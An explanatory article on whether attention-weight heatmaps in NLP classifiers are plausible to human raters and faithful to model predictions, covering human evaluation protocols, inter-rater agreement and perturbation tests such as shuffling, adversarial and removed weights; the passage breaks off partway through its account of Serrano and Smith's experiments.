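# Human judgements of attention weights and their relation to measured effects on model predictions

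## What are attention weights, and what does it mean to call them interpretable?

Attention is a component of many neural networks that process language. It gives each word of an input text a number, called the attention weight, and uses these numbers to combine the vectors that represent the words into a single vector. Because the weights are never negative and sum to 1, they can look like each word's share of importance. Researchers often shade the text by weight, with darker shading for larger weights, and present the resulting attention map, or heatmap, as an explanation of the network's output. Whether these maps explain the output has been disputed since 2019. The dispute is partly about whether people find the maps sensible and partly about whether the output would change if the weights did. A person can find a map sensible even when its weights have almost no influence on the output.

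### From words to weights

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced attention to improve machine translation. Earlier systems encoded the whole source sentence as one fixed-length vector and translated from that alone, which worked badly for long sentences. The paper's system kept one vector per source word and computed a new weighted average of these vectors for each word of the translation. When trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the English-to-French system scored 26.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human reference translations, while the same kind of network without attention scored 17.82.

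A classifier needs only one weighted average, because it outputs one label instead of a sentence. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set out the version that several later studies adopted. An encoder turns the *T* words of the input into *T* vectors, called hidden states:

$$h_1, \dots, h_T = \mathrm{Enc}(x_1, \dots, x_T)$$

The encoder is usually a bidirectional recurrent network. It processes the text word by word, once in each direction, and carries information from one word to the next, so each word's hidden state also contains some information about the words around it.

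A scoring function then gives each hidden state a single number. In the additive form, which comes from Bahdanau and colleagues, the score is

$$e_t = v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 Q)$$

Here *v*, *W*₁ and *W*₂ are parameters that the network learns in training. The query, *Q*, is a vector that the function compares with each word; in question answering, it represents the question. A common alternative divides the dot product of the hidden state and the query by the square root of their dimension. Jain and Wallace tried both and got broadly similar results.

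Scores can have any size and either sign. The softmax function turns them into weights:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} \exp(e_k)}$$

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes them sum to 1. Finally the network takes the weighted sum of the hidden states and passes it to the classifier:

$$h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$$

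The classifier has parameters θ, and σ converts its output into probabilities for the labels. Training usually provides no target values for the attention weights. It adjusts all the parameters together to predict the correct labels, and the attention weights take whatever values help with that.

Take a three-word review, "plot was terrible", and suppose that the scoring function returns 1, 0 and 2.

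| Word | Score | Exponential of the score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| plot | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
| was | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |
| terrible | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 |

Each weight is one exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials, 11.107. A heatmap shades each word in proportion to its weight, so "terrible" is dark, "plot" is pale and "was" is almost white. Bahdanau and colleagues drew their heatmaps as grids, with the source words along one side, the translated words along the other and a grey level in every cell. A classifier with one attention distribution produces a single row of such a grid, so the shading can be placed over the text itself.

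The heatmap shows only the weights, but the classifier receives the sum of each weight multiplied by its hidden state. Suppose each hidden state is a single number: 0.2 for "plot", 0 for "was" and −1 for "terrible", with a negative sum meaning a bad review. The sum is 0.049 + 0 − 0.665 = −0.616, and "terrible" makes it negative. Suppose instead that the encoder has carried the negative sense of "terrible" into the hidden states of its neighbours, so that all three are −1. The sum is then −1 whatever the weights are, since they add up to 1. The heatmap would look the same in both cases.

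### One text or two, one layer or many

Not every task has a natural query. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes single-sequence tasks, where the input is one text, from pair-sequence tasks, where it is two. Classifying the sentiment of a film review is a single-sequence task. Answering a question about a passage and natural language inference are both pair-sequence tasks. In natural language inference, the network predicts whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Translation belongs to a separate category, generation, because its output is a text.

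In a pair-sequence task, the query comes from the second text. In natural language inference, for example, the query comes from the hypothesis, so a different hypothesis can produce different weights over the words of the same premise. A single-sequence task has no second text to supply the query. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, point out that the query is then either a learned parameter that is the same for every input or absent from the formula. Vashishth and colleagues argue that attention in single-sequence tasks is a gate, which controls how much of each hidden state passes through, and that its weights should not count as attention.

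Most of the studies with human judges used the set-up described so far, which has one attention layer between a recurrent encoder and a classifier. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) lists five works that evaluate attention with people. All five entries include recurrent networks, and two also include a transformer.

Transformers, the design behind today's large language models, use self-attention, in which each word has its own query and its own set of weights over the words of the same text. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, and the layers are stacked. One input therefore produces many attention maps, with further computation between most of them and the output. A result about the single map of a recurrent classifier does not automatically apply to a transformer.

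### Three things "interpretable" can mean

Someone who calls an attention map interpretable may mean that it looks sensible, that it accurately reflects how the network makes its predictions, or that it is useful. The literature calls the first two properties plausibility and faithfulness, and much of the argument about attention comes from confusing them.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. Both definitions follow Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, who complain that many papers do not state which of the two they are evaluating. Someone shown "plot was terrible" with the last word shaded and the prediction "negative" will probably find the explanation convincing. They need to know English to judge this, but nothing about the network. *Aligning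 Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines an interpretation as plausible if it convincingly supports the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct or the interpretation is faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger of confusing plausibility with faithfulness through the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible explanation that is not faithful may be the worst kind to give this judge, worse than an obviously odd one. That seems right, since an odd explanation would at least make the judge suspicious.

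Faithfulness must be defined more narrowly before anyone can test it on a heatmap. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a claim that certain parts of the input were more relevant to the decision than others. A reader sees shaded words, but the weights apply to hidden states, which, as Bastings and Filippova stress, may already have mixed in information from other words. Jain and Wallace ask about the words. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, deliberately ask an easier question, which is whether the weights rank the hidden states by their importance to the output, leaving the encoder aside. A map could pass this test and still mislead a reader about the words. Serrano and Smith also reserve "interpretable" for models whose explanations both make sense to people and give the true reasons for the decision, so plausibility alone is not enough. A wrong label does not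 count against a model here, because an explanation can be faithful even when the decision it explains is mistaken.

Usefulness is a separate matter, and it depends on who the user is and what they are trying to do. Bastings and Filippova observe that papers on attention often don't state who the user is, but typically imply a developer who wants to know what the model is doing. Faithfulness matters most to that developer, and agreement with human intuition matters less, because the model may not work the way a person would. Other users have different goals, and Bastings and Filippova cite an experiment by Strout and colleagues in which people finished a task faster with attention trained on human markings than with random attention or attention without that training.

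A gain of this kind does not establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system than without it, because nice-looking highlights would accompany correct answers. But by design, every highlight would be false as an account of the model.

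### How heatmaps became explanations

Bahdanau and colleagues, who published the earliest attention maps for text, did not cherry-pick their four examples. They call one sentence arbitrary and drew the other three at random from test sentences of moderate length. The large weights mostly ran along the diagonal, as one would expect for English and French, and left it in sensible places. For "European Economic Area", the network matched "zone" with "Area" and then worked backwards through the phrase. They concluded that the alignments "agree well with our intuition", which is a judgement of plausibility made by the people who built the system.

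Attention maps for translation can be checked, because a bilingual reader knows roughly which words correspond. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) includes reference alignments next to its own models' maps, but it compares those maps by eye with earlier ones, which had looked sharper. Work on reading comprehension and inference adopted attention maps too, usually without a comparable reference. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) wrote that attention allowed them to visualise the model's inference process. *Gated-Attention Readers for Text Comprehension* (2016) presents one example in the main text, to give an insight into the "reading process", and several more in an appendix. *Textual Entailment with Structured Attentions and Composition* (2017) presents two examples, chosen by hand for "both generality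 and non-triviality".

Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues (2015) were unusually open about how they chose and interpreted their examples in *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention*. They said that they had hand-picked them from ten random samples for each model. In one example, the network put weight on "pink", the colour of a coat, and not on "yellow", the colour of a toy, which they took as a sign of contextual understanding. They also warned readers to take such interpretations with care, because their classifier received both the weighted sum of the premise and the last output vector of the recurrent network, so information could reach the decision without passing through the attention weights. The simpler classifiers in the later debate do not have this route, but their hidden states still mix information from different words.

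A few chosen examples can show that a network sometimes produces a sensible map, but not how often it does or whether the output depended on the weights. The stronger reading, that attention weights explain a model's output, spread anyway. Jain and Wallace quote a 2016 paper by Li and colleagues for what had become the common view: "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models." The view persisted after the controversy, and *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022) still describes each weight as "a direct indication of how important each feature vector is".

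Jain and Wallace objected that, as far as they knew, nobody had formally tested the underlying assumption that the words with high weights are responsible for the output. They noted that one of the two had earlier presented attention as a source of interpretability. In their first example, two quite different sets of weights gave practically the same prediction for a hostile film review. The word "waste" stands out in the heatmap of one set, which looks like a good explanation of the prediction, while "was" stands out in the other.

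Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They criticised the experiments and argued that the conclusion depends on what one wants from an explanation. They argued that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", and that if the aim is a plausible rationale, an alternative map does not make the first one false or meaningless. They said that this definition requires asking people what they think of the maps, which Jain and Wallace had not done. Wiegreffe and Pinter had not done it either, and listed it as future work.

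## How do researchers ask people whether an attention map makes sense?

Researchers use five main methods. They ask raters to give a yes/no judgement of a map's top words, choose between two maps, or rate a map on a scale. They also ask raters to mark the important words without seeing a map, or to use a map to guess the model's output. These methods measure different things, and none directly measures whether the attention weights affected the prediction.

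Any rater who knows English can judge whether "terrible" is a good reason to call "plot was terrible" a negative review. But the text and its shading look the same whether or not the weight on "terrible" drove the model's prediction. So even when researchers ask about the model, raters can only judge whether the highlighted words support the label.

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, Mohseni and Ragan (2018) divide human evaluations into those where people review an existing explanation and those where people pick out the relevant parts of the input without seeing one. They expect reviewers to favour explanations that match their own logic and background knowledge, and warn that seeing an explanation might bias a reviewer's perception.

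| Protocol | Does the rater see a map? | Answer | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance verdict | Yes | Yes or no | Share of maps with a "yes" |
| Preference | Yes, two for the same input | The better map | Share of inputs on which each map wins |
| Graded rating | Yes | A number on a scale | Average rating |
| Marking | No | A set of words | Overlap between those words and the attention weights |
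| Guessing | Yes | The model's output, or the true label | Share of correct guesses |

### Judging a map: verdicts, preferences and ratings

Vashishth and colleagues asked annotators whether the three words with the highest attention weights were relevant to the model's prediction. They used IMDB film reviews and bAbI, a set of short artificial stories with questions such as where a character is. For each dataset, they mixed 100 inputs that had the model's own attention weights with 100 that had the weights randomly shuffled among the words. They then calculated the percentage of "yes" answers, split by whether the weights were original or shuffled and whether the prediction was correct. Although annotators were asked about the model's prediction, this percentage measures how often the top words look like good evidence for the label.

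Raters answering a preference question only have to compare options, so they don't need to decide how relevant something must be to count as relevant. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, two copies of a film review along with its classification. Each copy highlighted the three sentences with the largest weights in a different model. These models gave weights to sentences instead of words. Workers chose the copy whose highlights better supported the classification, or answered "equal".

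One model learned its attention weights from sentences that people had marked as reasons, and the other had ordinary attention. Workers preferred the model trained on human markings for 43% of the reviews and ordinary attention for 20%, and rated the two equal for 36%. Bastings and Filippova cite this work as showing that people finished a task faster, but the cited paper reports only which highlights workers chose, not completion times.

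Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, compared whole heatmaps from two recurrent networks. Annotators saw the input, both heatmaps and both predictions, and chose the better heatmap on three criteria:

- overall, which one better explains the prediction;
- completeness, or which one highlights all the words necessary for the prediction;
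- correctness, or which one highlights only important words.

"Correctness" here depends on which words the annotator considers important, so it is not the same as faithfulness. A map that wins on all three criteria is the one that people find more convincing. Preferences are also relative, so if both maps are poor, the preferred one may still be poor. The "equal" option in the study by Strout and colleagues doesn't solve this, because workers were to choose it both when the two sets of highlights were equally supportive and when neither was supportive.

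Some researchers ask people to score each map on a scale. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) did this for photographs in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, though their heatmaps came from a method called Grad-CAM and not from attention. They recruited 200 people on Mechanical Turk, who each looked at 14 images and rated from 1 to 10 "how good" the AI was at explaining the object in the image. The researchers discarded the ratings for the first four images, which were for training and attention checks. Because some people give higher numbers than others, they subtracted each participant's average before analysing the ratings. Nobody rated any heatmap below 3, even though several were poor by the researchers' other measures, so a 5 on such a scale is a lower rating than it looks.

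In the instructions, the researchers told participants that the heatmaps explain "what parts the AI used to make its classification decision". Participants therefore had to assume that the maps were faithful to the model, so their ratings cannot test whether this was true. The researchers say that they assume explanations with high fidelity to the model. The ratings measure how satisfactory the highlighted region looks to someone who already believes that the model used it.

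### Marking the words without seeing a map

In the marking protocol, raters mark the words that support their decision, which form a human rationale. They don't see the attention map, so it cannot sway them. Researchers then compare the rationale with the map. Sen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2020), in *Human Attention Maps for Text Classification*, asked people to decide whether a restaurant review was positive, negative or neither, and then to highlight the words that indicated the sentiment they had chosen.

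The human marks are yes or no and the attention weights are continuous, so the comparison needs a score that handles both. Sen and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen marked word has a larger weight than a randomly chosen unmarked word, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means every marked word has a larger weight than every unmarked one, and 0.5 means no relation.

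In the earlier example, the weights were 0.245 for "plot", 0.090 for "was" and 0.665 for "terrible". If a rater marks only "terrible", the AUC is 1. If the rater marks only "plot", the AUC is 0.5, because "plot" outweighs "was" but not "terrible". The AUC depends only on the order of the weights, so a nearly flat map with weights of 0.33, 0.32 and 0.35 would also score 1 for the rater who marked "terrible", although a reader could barely see any difference in its shading.

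This protocol measures whether the large weights fall on the words that people would give as reasons for the label. The overlap score can be low because the model misclassified the text, because it classified the text correctly using cues that people would not use, or because the map misrepresents what the model used.

### A reusable standard: the Mohseni benchmark

Preferences and ratings apply only to the maps that raters saw, so researchers have to collect new ones for each new model. They can reuse markings, which do not depend on any particular map. Mohseni and Ragan released a first version of a standard, reusable set of markings in 2018. For the text part of the set, two electrical engineers and two physicians highlighted words in online posts about electronics and medicine.

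The version that Mohseni and colleagues published in 2021 uses crowd workers instead. It covers 200 IMDB film reviews, 200 posts from the 20 Newsgroups collection and 1,100 photographs, each marked by ten people. Each session had 12 items, and the first two, which were the same for everyone, served as an attention check. For film reviews, workers were asked to select words and phrases that explain the review's positive or negative sentiment.

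The researchers combined the ten sets of markings into a single mask that gives each word a score between 0 and 1. Words that more people selected score higher, so the mask, unlike a single rater's marks, distinguishes a word that almost everyone considers important from one that only a few people picked.

To evaluate an explanation, they compute its mean absolute error against the mask:

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |a_i - m_i|$$

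Here *aᵢ* is the explanation's score for part *i* of the input, *mᵢ* is the mask's score for the same part, and *n* is the number of parts. The researchers normalise both sets of scores first, and an error of 0 means that the normalised scores are identical. Attention weights would need this step because they sum to 1 over the whole text, while the scores in a mask do not. In a 200-word review the average attention weight is only 0.005, so without rescaling even a sensible map would be far from the mask.

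Mohseni and colleagues tested the benchmark on 100 photographs of cats and dogs. They scored heatmaps against the masks, which combine annotators' markings, and these scores had a correlation of 0.43 with people's ratings of the same heatmaps. The correlation was 0.27 when they scored the heatmaps against a plain outline of the animal. The masks therefore come closer than an outline to what people want from an explanation, probably because annotators picked out features such as faces, while an outline treats every part of the animal alike. But a correlation of 0.43 is moderate, so the masks can't replace asking people to rate the maps. The researchers did not repeat the test on text.

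They also state that the benchmark does not measure an explanation's fidelity to the model. The difference is clearest when the model makes a mistake. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, gives the example of a negative review that praises Steve Martin before expressing disappointment with his film. A classifier labelled it positive, and the words that mattered for this prediction included "funniest" and "hilarious". Someone asked to explain why the review is negative would instead mark words like "disappointment". An unfaithful explanation that highlighted "disappointment" would then score higher against the human mask than a faithful explanation of the mistake.

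### Guessing the output

The guessing protocol measures simulatability, or how well a person given an explanation can predict the model's output. In Nguyen's experiment, crowd workers saw a whole text with 10 or 20 words highlighted, guessed the model's output and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. A guess counted as correct if it matched the output, even when the output was wrong. The highlighted words were selected by three explanation methods other than attention, or at random as a baseline.

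This is the only one of the five protocols in which the model's behaviour determines whether a rater's answer is right. However, workers can often guess the output from the text alone, because a good classifier's output usually matches a competent reader's judgement. Nguyen therefore included many texts that the model had misclassified, since correct guesses about those are much better evidence that the highlights helped. With ten random words highlighted, workers guessed the output for 65% of the positive film reviews that the model had classified correctly, but for only 36% of those it had got wrong.

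Some variants ask people for the true label instead of the model's output. This measures whether the highlighted words are enough for a person to recognise the right answer, and the model's behaviour is not part of the scoring. Asking for the output does not show that the weights influenced it either. If a map shades negative words whenever the output is negative, people will guess the output well whether or not the classifier depended on those weights.

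The choice of protocol depends on what the explanation is for. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni ran separate human evaluations of how well explanations reveal a model's behaviour, justify its predictions and help people investigate uncertain predictions. The explanation methods they compared had different strengths, so a high score for one purpose is weak evidence that a method suits another.

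### Design choices that can change the result

Mohankumar and colleagues used 15 computer science graduates from their own institutions as raters, while Strout and colleagues used crowd workers with the "Master" qualification, which Mechanical Turk gives to its best workers. The choice of rater may not matter much for restaurant reviews, since almost anyone who reads English can recognise a complaint. But a physician and a lay reader may well disagree about which words are important in a post about medicine, and if they do, the score depends partly on who the raters are.

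Researchers have to choose how many words to show raters. Showing only the top three hides the size of the weights, so a map with one dominant word can look the same as a map where three words barely outrank the rest. It is also unclear how a rater should judge a map when only two of the three words are relevant. Shading every word by its weight avoids the cut-off, but raters must then decide how much a faintly shaded comma should count against a map. Strout and colleagues showed three sentences partly because their two models had the same top sentence in 18.6% of reviews, and raters shown only that sentence would have had nothing to compare.

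Mohseni and Ragan told their experts to highlight words without which they could not recognise the topic. The later crowd workers selected words that were "most representative" of it. These instructions can lead to different markings. If a post mentions circuits ten times, every mention is representative, but a reader could miss any one of them and still recognise the topic. Timing may matter too. In a pilot by Sen and colleagues, agreement between participants was 73% when they read the whole review before marking anything and 69% when they marked as they read. The pilot had only eight participants, so this is at most weak evidence that timing matters.

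Raters can be shown either the model's prediction or the true label. If a study uses only correct predictions, the two are identical, and raters never judge the explanation of an error. Strout and colleagues compared a model trained on human markings with one that used ordinary attention, and they kept only the 166 of 200 test reviews that both models had classified correctly. Among the reviews that both models misclassified, they noticed that the model trained on human markings tended to highlight sentences supporting the wrong classification, while ordinary attention more often highlighted sentences supporting the right one. They call this analysis too small to be conclusive. With errors included, raters who saw the wrong prediction might prefer the highlights from the model trained on human markings, and raters who saw the true label might prefer those from ordinary attention.

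Some studies also show raters shuffled or random maps. If raters call 85% of maps relevant, the figure means little without knowing how often they would say the same of an arbitrary map. In a study by Vashishth and colleagues, raters accepted most original maps and few shuffled ones. Strout and colleagues ran a similar check with random sentences. Workers preferred ordinary attention for 57% of reviews, preferred the random sentences for 16% and called the two equal for 27%. Random sentences are a weak comparison, as the researchers acknowledge, because most sentences in a long review describe the plot or the cast. These baselines show that raters respond to where the weights are, but they do not establish that the model does too.

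The researchers in the attention studies described here did not ask about trust, and Nguyen asked workers only how confident they were in their own guesses. Trust appears to depend on more than the explanation. Mohseni and colleagues summarise two studies in which the model's accuracy and the explanation's fidelity both affected users' trust, and another in which misleading explanations significantly increased it. If raters are asked about trust after watching the model get ten reviews right, their answers will probably reflect those successes as well as the maps. Asking the same people again in a different order would not separate the two influences, because participants cannot unlearn what a study has already shown them, as Mohseni and colleagues point out.

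### What agreement between raters measures

Researchers often report inter-annotator agreement to show that their human judgements are reliable. The raw percentage of matching answers can mislead, because two raters who say "yes" to almost everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, from a 1960 paper by Cohen, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *pₒ* is the observed share of items on which the two raters agree. The chance share, *pₑ*, is the agreement one would expect if each rater kept the same overall proportion of "yes" and "no" answers but gave them independently of the other. For raters A and B it is

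$$p_e = p_A(\text{yes})\,p_B(\text{yes}) + p_A(\text{no})\,p_B(\text{no})$$

Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict. Suppose two raters judge 100 maps, half of them shuffled, and answer as follows.

| | B: relevant | B: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: relevant | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| A: not relevant | 3 | 47 | 50 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

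They agree on 92 maps, so *pₒ* is 0.92. The agreement expected by chance is 0.50 × 0.48 + 0.50 × 0.52 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84. Vashishth and colleagues report the same kappa for film reviews and 0.82 for bAbI and describe both as near-perfect agreement.

Kappa also depends on which maps the researchers include. Suppose they leave out the shuffled maps. The two raters now both say "relevant" for 90 maps and "not relevant" for two, and they split on the other eight as before. They still agree on 92 of 100, but A says "relevant" 95 times and B 93 times, which raises the chance share to 0.95 × 0.93 + 0.05 × 0.07 = 0.887. Kappa falls to about 0.29. Because including shuffled maps makes a high kappa easier to reach, studies with different mixtures are hard to compare by kappa alone.

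Quality control can also raise agreement. Strout and colleagues discarded the answers of workers who failed a question with a known answer, and Nguyen made one task in five a test question. Such checks remove careless workers, but they can also remove careful workers who understand the task differently from the researchers. Majority voting hides some of the remaining disagreement, because a vote of two to one produces the same verdict as a vote of three to none.

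A high kappa means only that the raters share a criterion. Suppose both say yes whenever at least one top word expresses the predicted sentiment. They will agree on every map, and kappa will be 1 as long as some maps pass and others fail. But neither rater has used any information about what the model did with its weights. If one model depended heavily on its attention weights and another would give the same output with any weights, but both produced the same maps and predictions for the same texts, the raters would give the same answers and kappa would be 1 for both models. A low kappa suggests that the verdict on a map depends on which rater saw it.

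## How is the effect of attention weights on a prediction measured?

Researchers measure the effect of attention weights on a prediction in two ways. In the first, they alter a model's attention weights, or remove the hidden states with the largest weights, and record how much the output changes. In the second, they leave the model unchanged and check whether its attention weights agree with another measure of each word's importance. Neither method uses human judges. The best-known experiments are in three 2019 papers, by Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith, and Wiegreffe and Pinter. The papers' conclusions seem to conflict, largely because their tests measure different things.

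### Shuffling the weights

In a permutation test, researchers run a trained model on a text, keep its hidden states as they are and shuffle the attention weights among the words. The classifier then computes a new output. The usual measure of the change is the total variation distance (TVD) between the old and new outputs:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}, \hat{y}') = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i} |\hat{y}_i - \hat{y}'_i|$$

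Here *ŷᵢ* is the probability of label *i*. TVD is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs that have no label in common. With two labels, it equals the change in the probability of either one.

Take "plot was terrible" again, with weights of 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665. Suppose this time that the three hidden states, before weighting, contribute −0.5, 0 and −3 to the score for "positive". The weighted sum is −2.12, which the sigmoid function converts into a probability of 0.11. If "was" and "terrible" swap weights, the sum is −0.39 and the probability is 0.40, so the TVD is about 0.30. Three weights can be arranged in six ways:

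| Weight on "plot" | Weight on "was" | Weight on "terrible" | Probability of "positive" | TVD from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The label is "negative" in every row. No set of weights could make it "positive", because none of the words contributes a positive amount. Shuffling the weights can almost quadruple the probability of "positive", but measuring only accuracy would miss this change.

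TVD can also understate a considerable change inside the classifier when the model is very confident. If shuffling moves the score from −1 to +1, the probability rises from 0.27 to 0.73. If it moves the score from −6 to −4, an equally large shift, the probability rises only from 0.002 to 0.018.

Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights for each test text 100 times and took the median total variation distance (TVD) between the original prediction and the new ones. Their ten datasets included film reviews, news articles, tweets about drug reactions, hospital discharge summaries, question answering and natural language inference. For the hostile film review in their opening example, the median TVD was 0.006. The model was already confident about this review, with an output of 0.01, which may partly explain why the prediction changed so little.

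Across the datasets, Jain and Wallace found many texts where one word had a large weight but shuffling the weights barely changed the output. A reader who saw a heatmap of those weights would naturally credit the prediction to that word. The clearest exception was a model that read discharge summaries and predicted whether the patient had diabetes. When it predicted diabetes, shuffling changed the output a lot. Jain and Wallace suggest this is because a few words are near-certain signs of the diagnosis, and shuffling takes weight away from them. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that, in the same results, random shuffling also changed the output in question answering on CNN news articles, where the model chooses among many possible answers.

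### Replacing the weights with uniform ones

A simple alternative to shuffling is to give every word the same weight. In the three-word example, weights of one third each produce a score of −1.17, a probability of 0.24 and a TVD of 0.13.

Wiegreffe and Pinter instead fixed the attention weights as uniform before training the rest of the model. They used six of the two-label datasets from Jain and Wallace and the same kind of model, a bidirectional LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. They compared models by F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds.

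Learned attention weights barely improved F1 over uniform weights on two news datasets. F1 was 0.964 with learned weights and 0.960 with uniform weights on AG News, and 0.942 and 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. The largest gap was on the diabetes dataset, at 0.775 and 0.706. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the news datasets are poor tests of whether attention explains predictions, because models don't need learned attention to do well on them.

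This comparison measures whether the task needs attention, not whether a particular trained model uses its weights. A model trained with uniform weights can adapt, for example by learning hidden states that are close to zero for unimportant words. A model trained with ordinary attention may instead rely on the weights to reduce the influence of those words, so it could do badly if the weights were made uniform after training.

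### Searching for a different map with the same output

Random shuffling gives an idea of what typical rearrangements do. Jain and Wallace also searched for the most extreme case, a set of weights as different as possible from the original that leaves the output almost unchanged. They called these weights adversarial. To measure how different two sets of weights are, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD):

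$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha, \alpha') = \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\alpha \,\|\, m) + \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\alpha' \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \frac{\alpha + \alpha'}{2}$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p_t \ln \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

The JSD is 0 when the two sets of attention weights are identical. It reaches its maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69, when no word has a nonzero weight in both. Swapping the weights of "was" and "terrible" gives a JSD of 0.25.

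For each text, an optimiser searched for several sets of weights that maximised the JSD from the original weights and from one another, while changing the output by a TVD of no more than 0.01 in classification or 0.05 in question answering. For many texts, the JSD came close to its maximum. Whether a single word dominated the original weights made only a weak difference. Texts that the model classified as diabetes were again an exception.

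Such a search would fail on "plot was terrible", because the output stays within 0.01 only if "terrible" keeps a weight between roughly 0.61 and 0.74. But a longer review might also contain "awful", with a tiny weight and the same contribution of −3. Swapping the two weights would then leave the output unchanged but move the dark shading from "terrible" to "awful". Long texts contain many pairs of words whose weights can be swapped this way.

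Wiegreffe and Pinter thought that this search had too much freedom, because it set the weights directly and separately for each text. They instead trained a complete second model, with its own attention layer, to imitate the first model's outputs while using different weights. For each text, training minimised

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

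where *a* is the adversary, *b* is the original model and λ sets how strongly training rewards different weights. One set of parameters now had to work for every text.

These adversaries were still quite successful. On IMDB reviews, one reached an average JSD of 0.615 from the original weights with an average TVD of only 0.022, and its F1 was 0.905, against 0.902 for the original model. An imitator that was not trained to have different weights had a TVD of 0.011, so moving the weights most of the way to the maximum JSD changed the predictions very little. The effect was larger on the diabetes dataset, where F1 fell to 0.690 at a JSD of 0.646.

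Wiegreffe and Pinter then asked whether the adversaries' weights were as informative as the original ones. They built a simple network that processes each word without its context and gave it fixed weights from another model. If the weights are higher for informative words, this network should classify well.

| F1 score | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST (film-review sentences) | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
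| LSTM with learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM with uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

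On all four datasets, the simple network performed better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. This is good evidence that trained attention weights are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they explain the LSTM's predictions, because the test measures how useful the weights are to a different model. The LSTM computed the weights after processing the whole text, so they may also contain some information from context.

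On SST and IMDB, the simple network did worse with the adversary's weights than with uniform ones. A likely reason is that the adversary's encoder moves sentiment information into the hidden states of unremarkable words, and its attention layer then puts weight there. A heatmap of those weights would look senseless to a person, but it could accurately show which hidden states the adversary relied on.

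### Removing the hidden states with the largest weights

Serrano and Smith tested whether the hidden states with the largest weights matter most to the decision. They set the weight of a hidden state to zero, rescaled the other weights to sum to 1, and ran the classifier again. Without rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero in a way the classifier never encountered in training.

Removing "terrible" from the example leaves weights of 0.73 on "plot" and 0.27 on "was". The probability of "positive" rises from 0.11 to 0.41, so the label stays negative. If "plot" had contributed +0.5 instead of −0.5, the probability would have risen to 0.59 and the label would have changed, which Serrano and Smith call a decision flip.

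Their four datasets were questions from Yahoo Answers, sorted into ten topics, and reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp, sorted into five or ten ratings. Some of their models had a single attention layer over all the words. Others were hierarchical, with one attention layer over the words of each sentence and a final one over the sentences. They tested only the final layer of these. They also varied the encoder, using a recurrent one, a convolutional one (which combines each word or sentence only with its close neighbours) or none.

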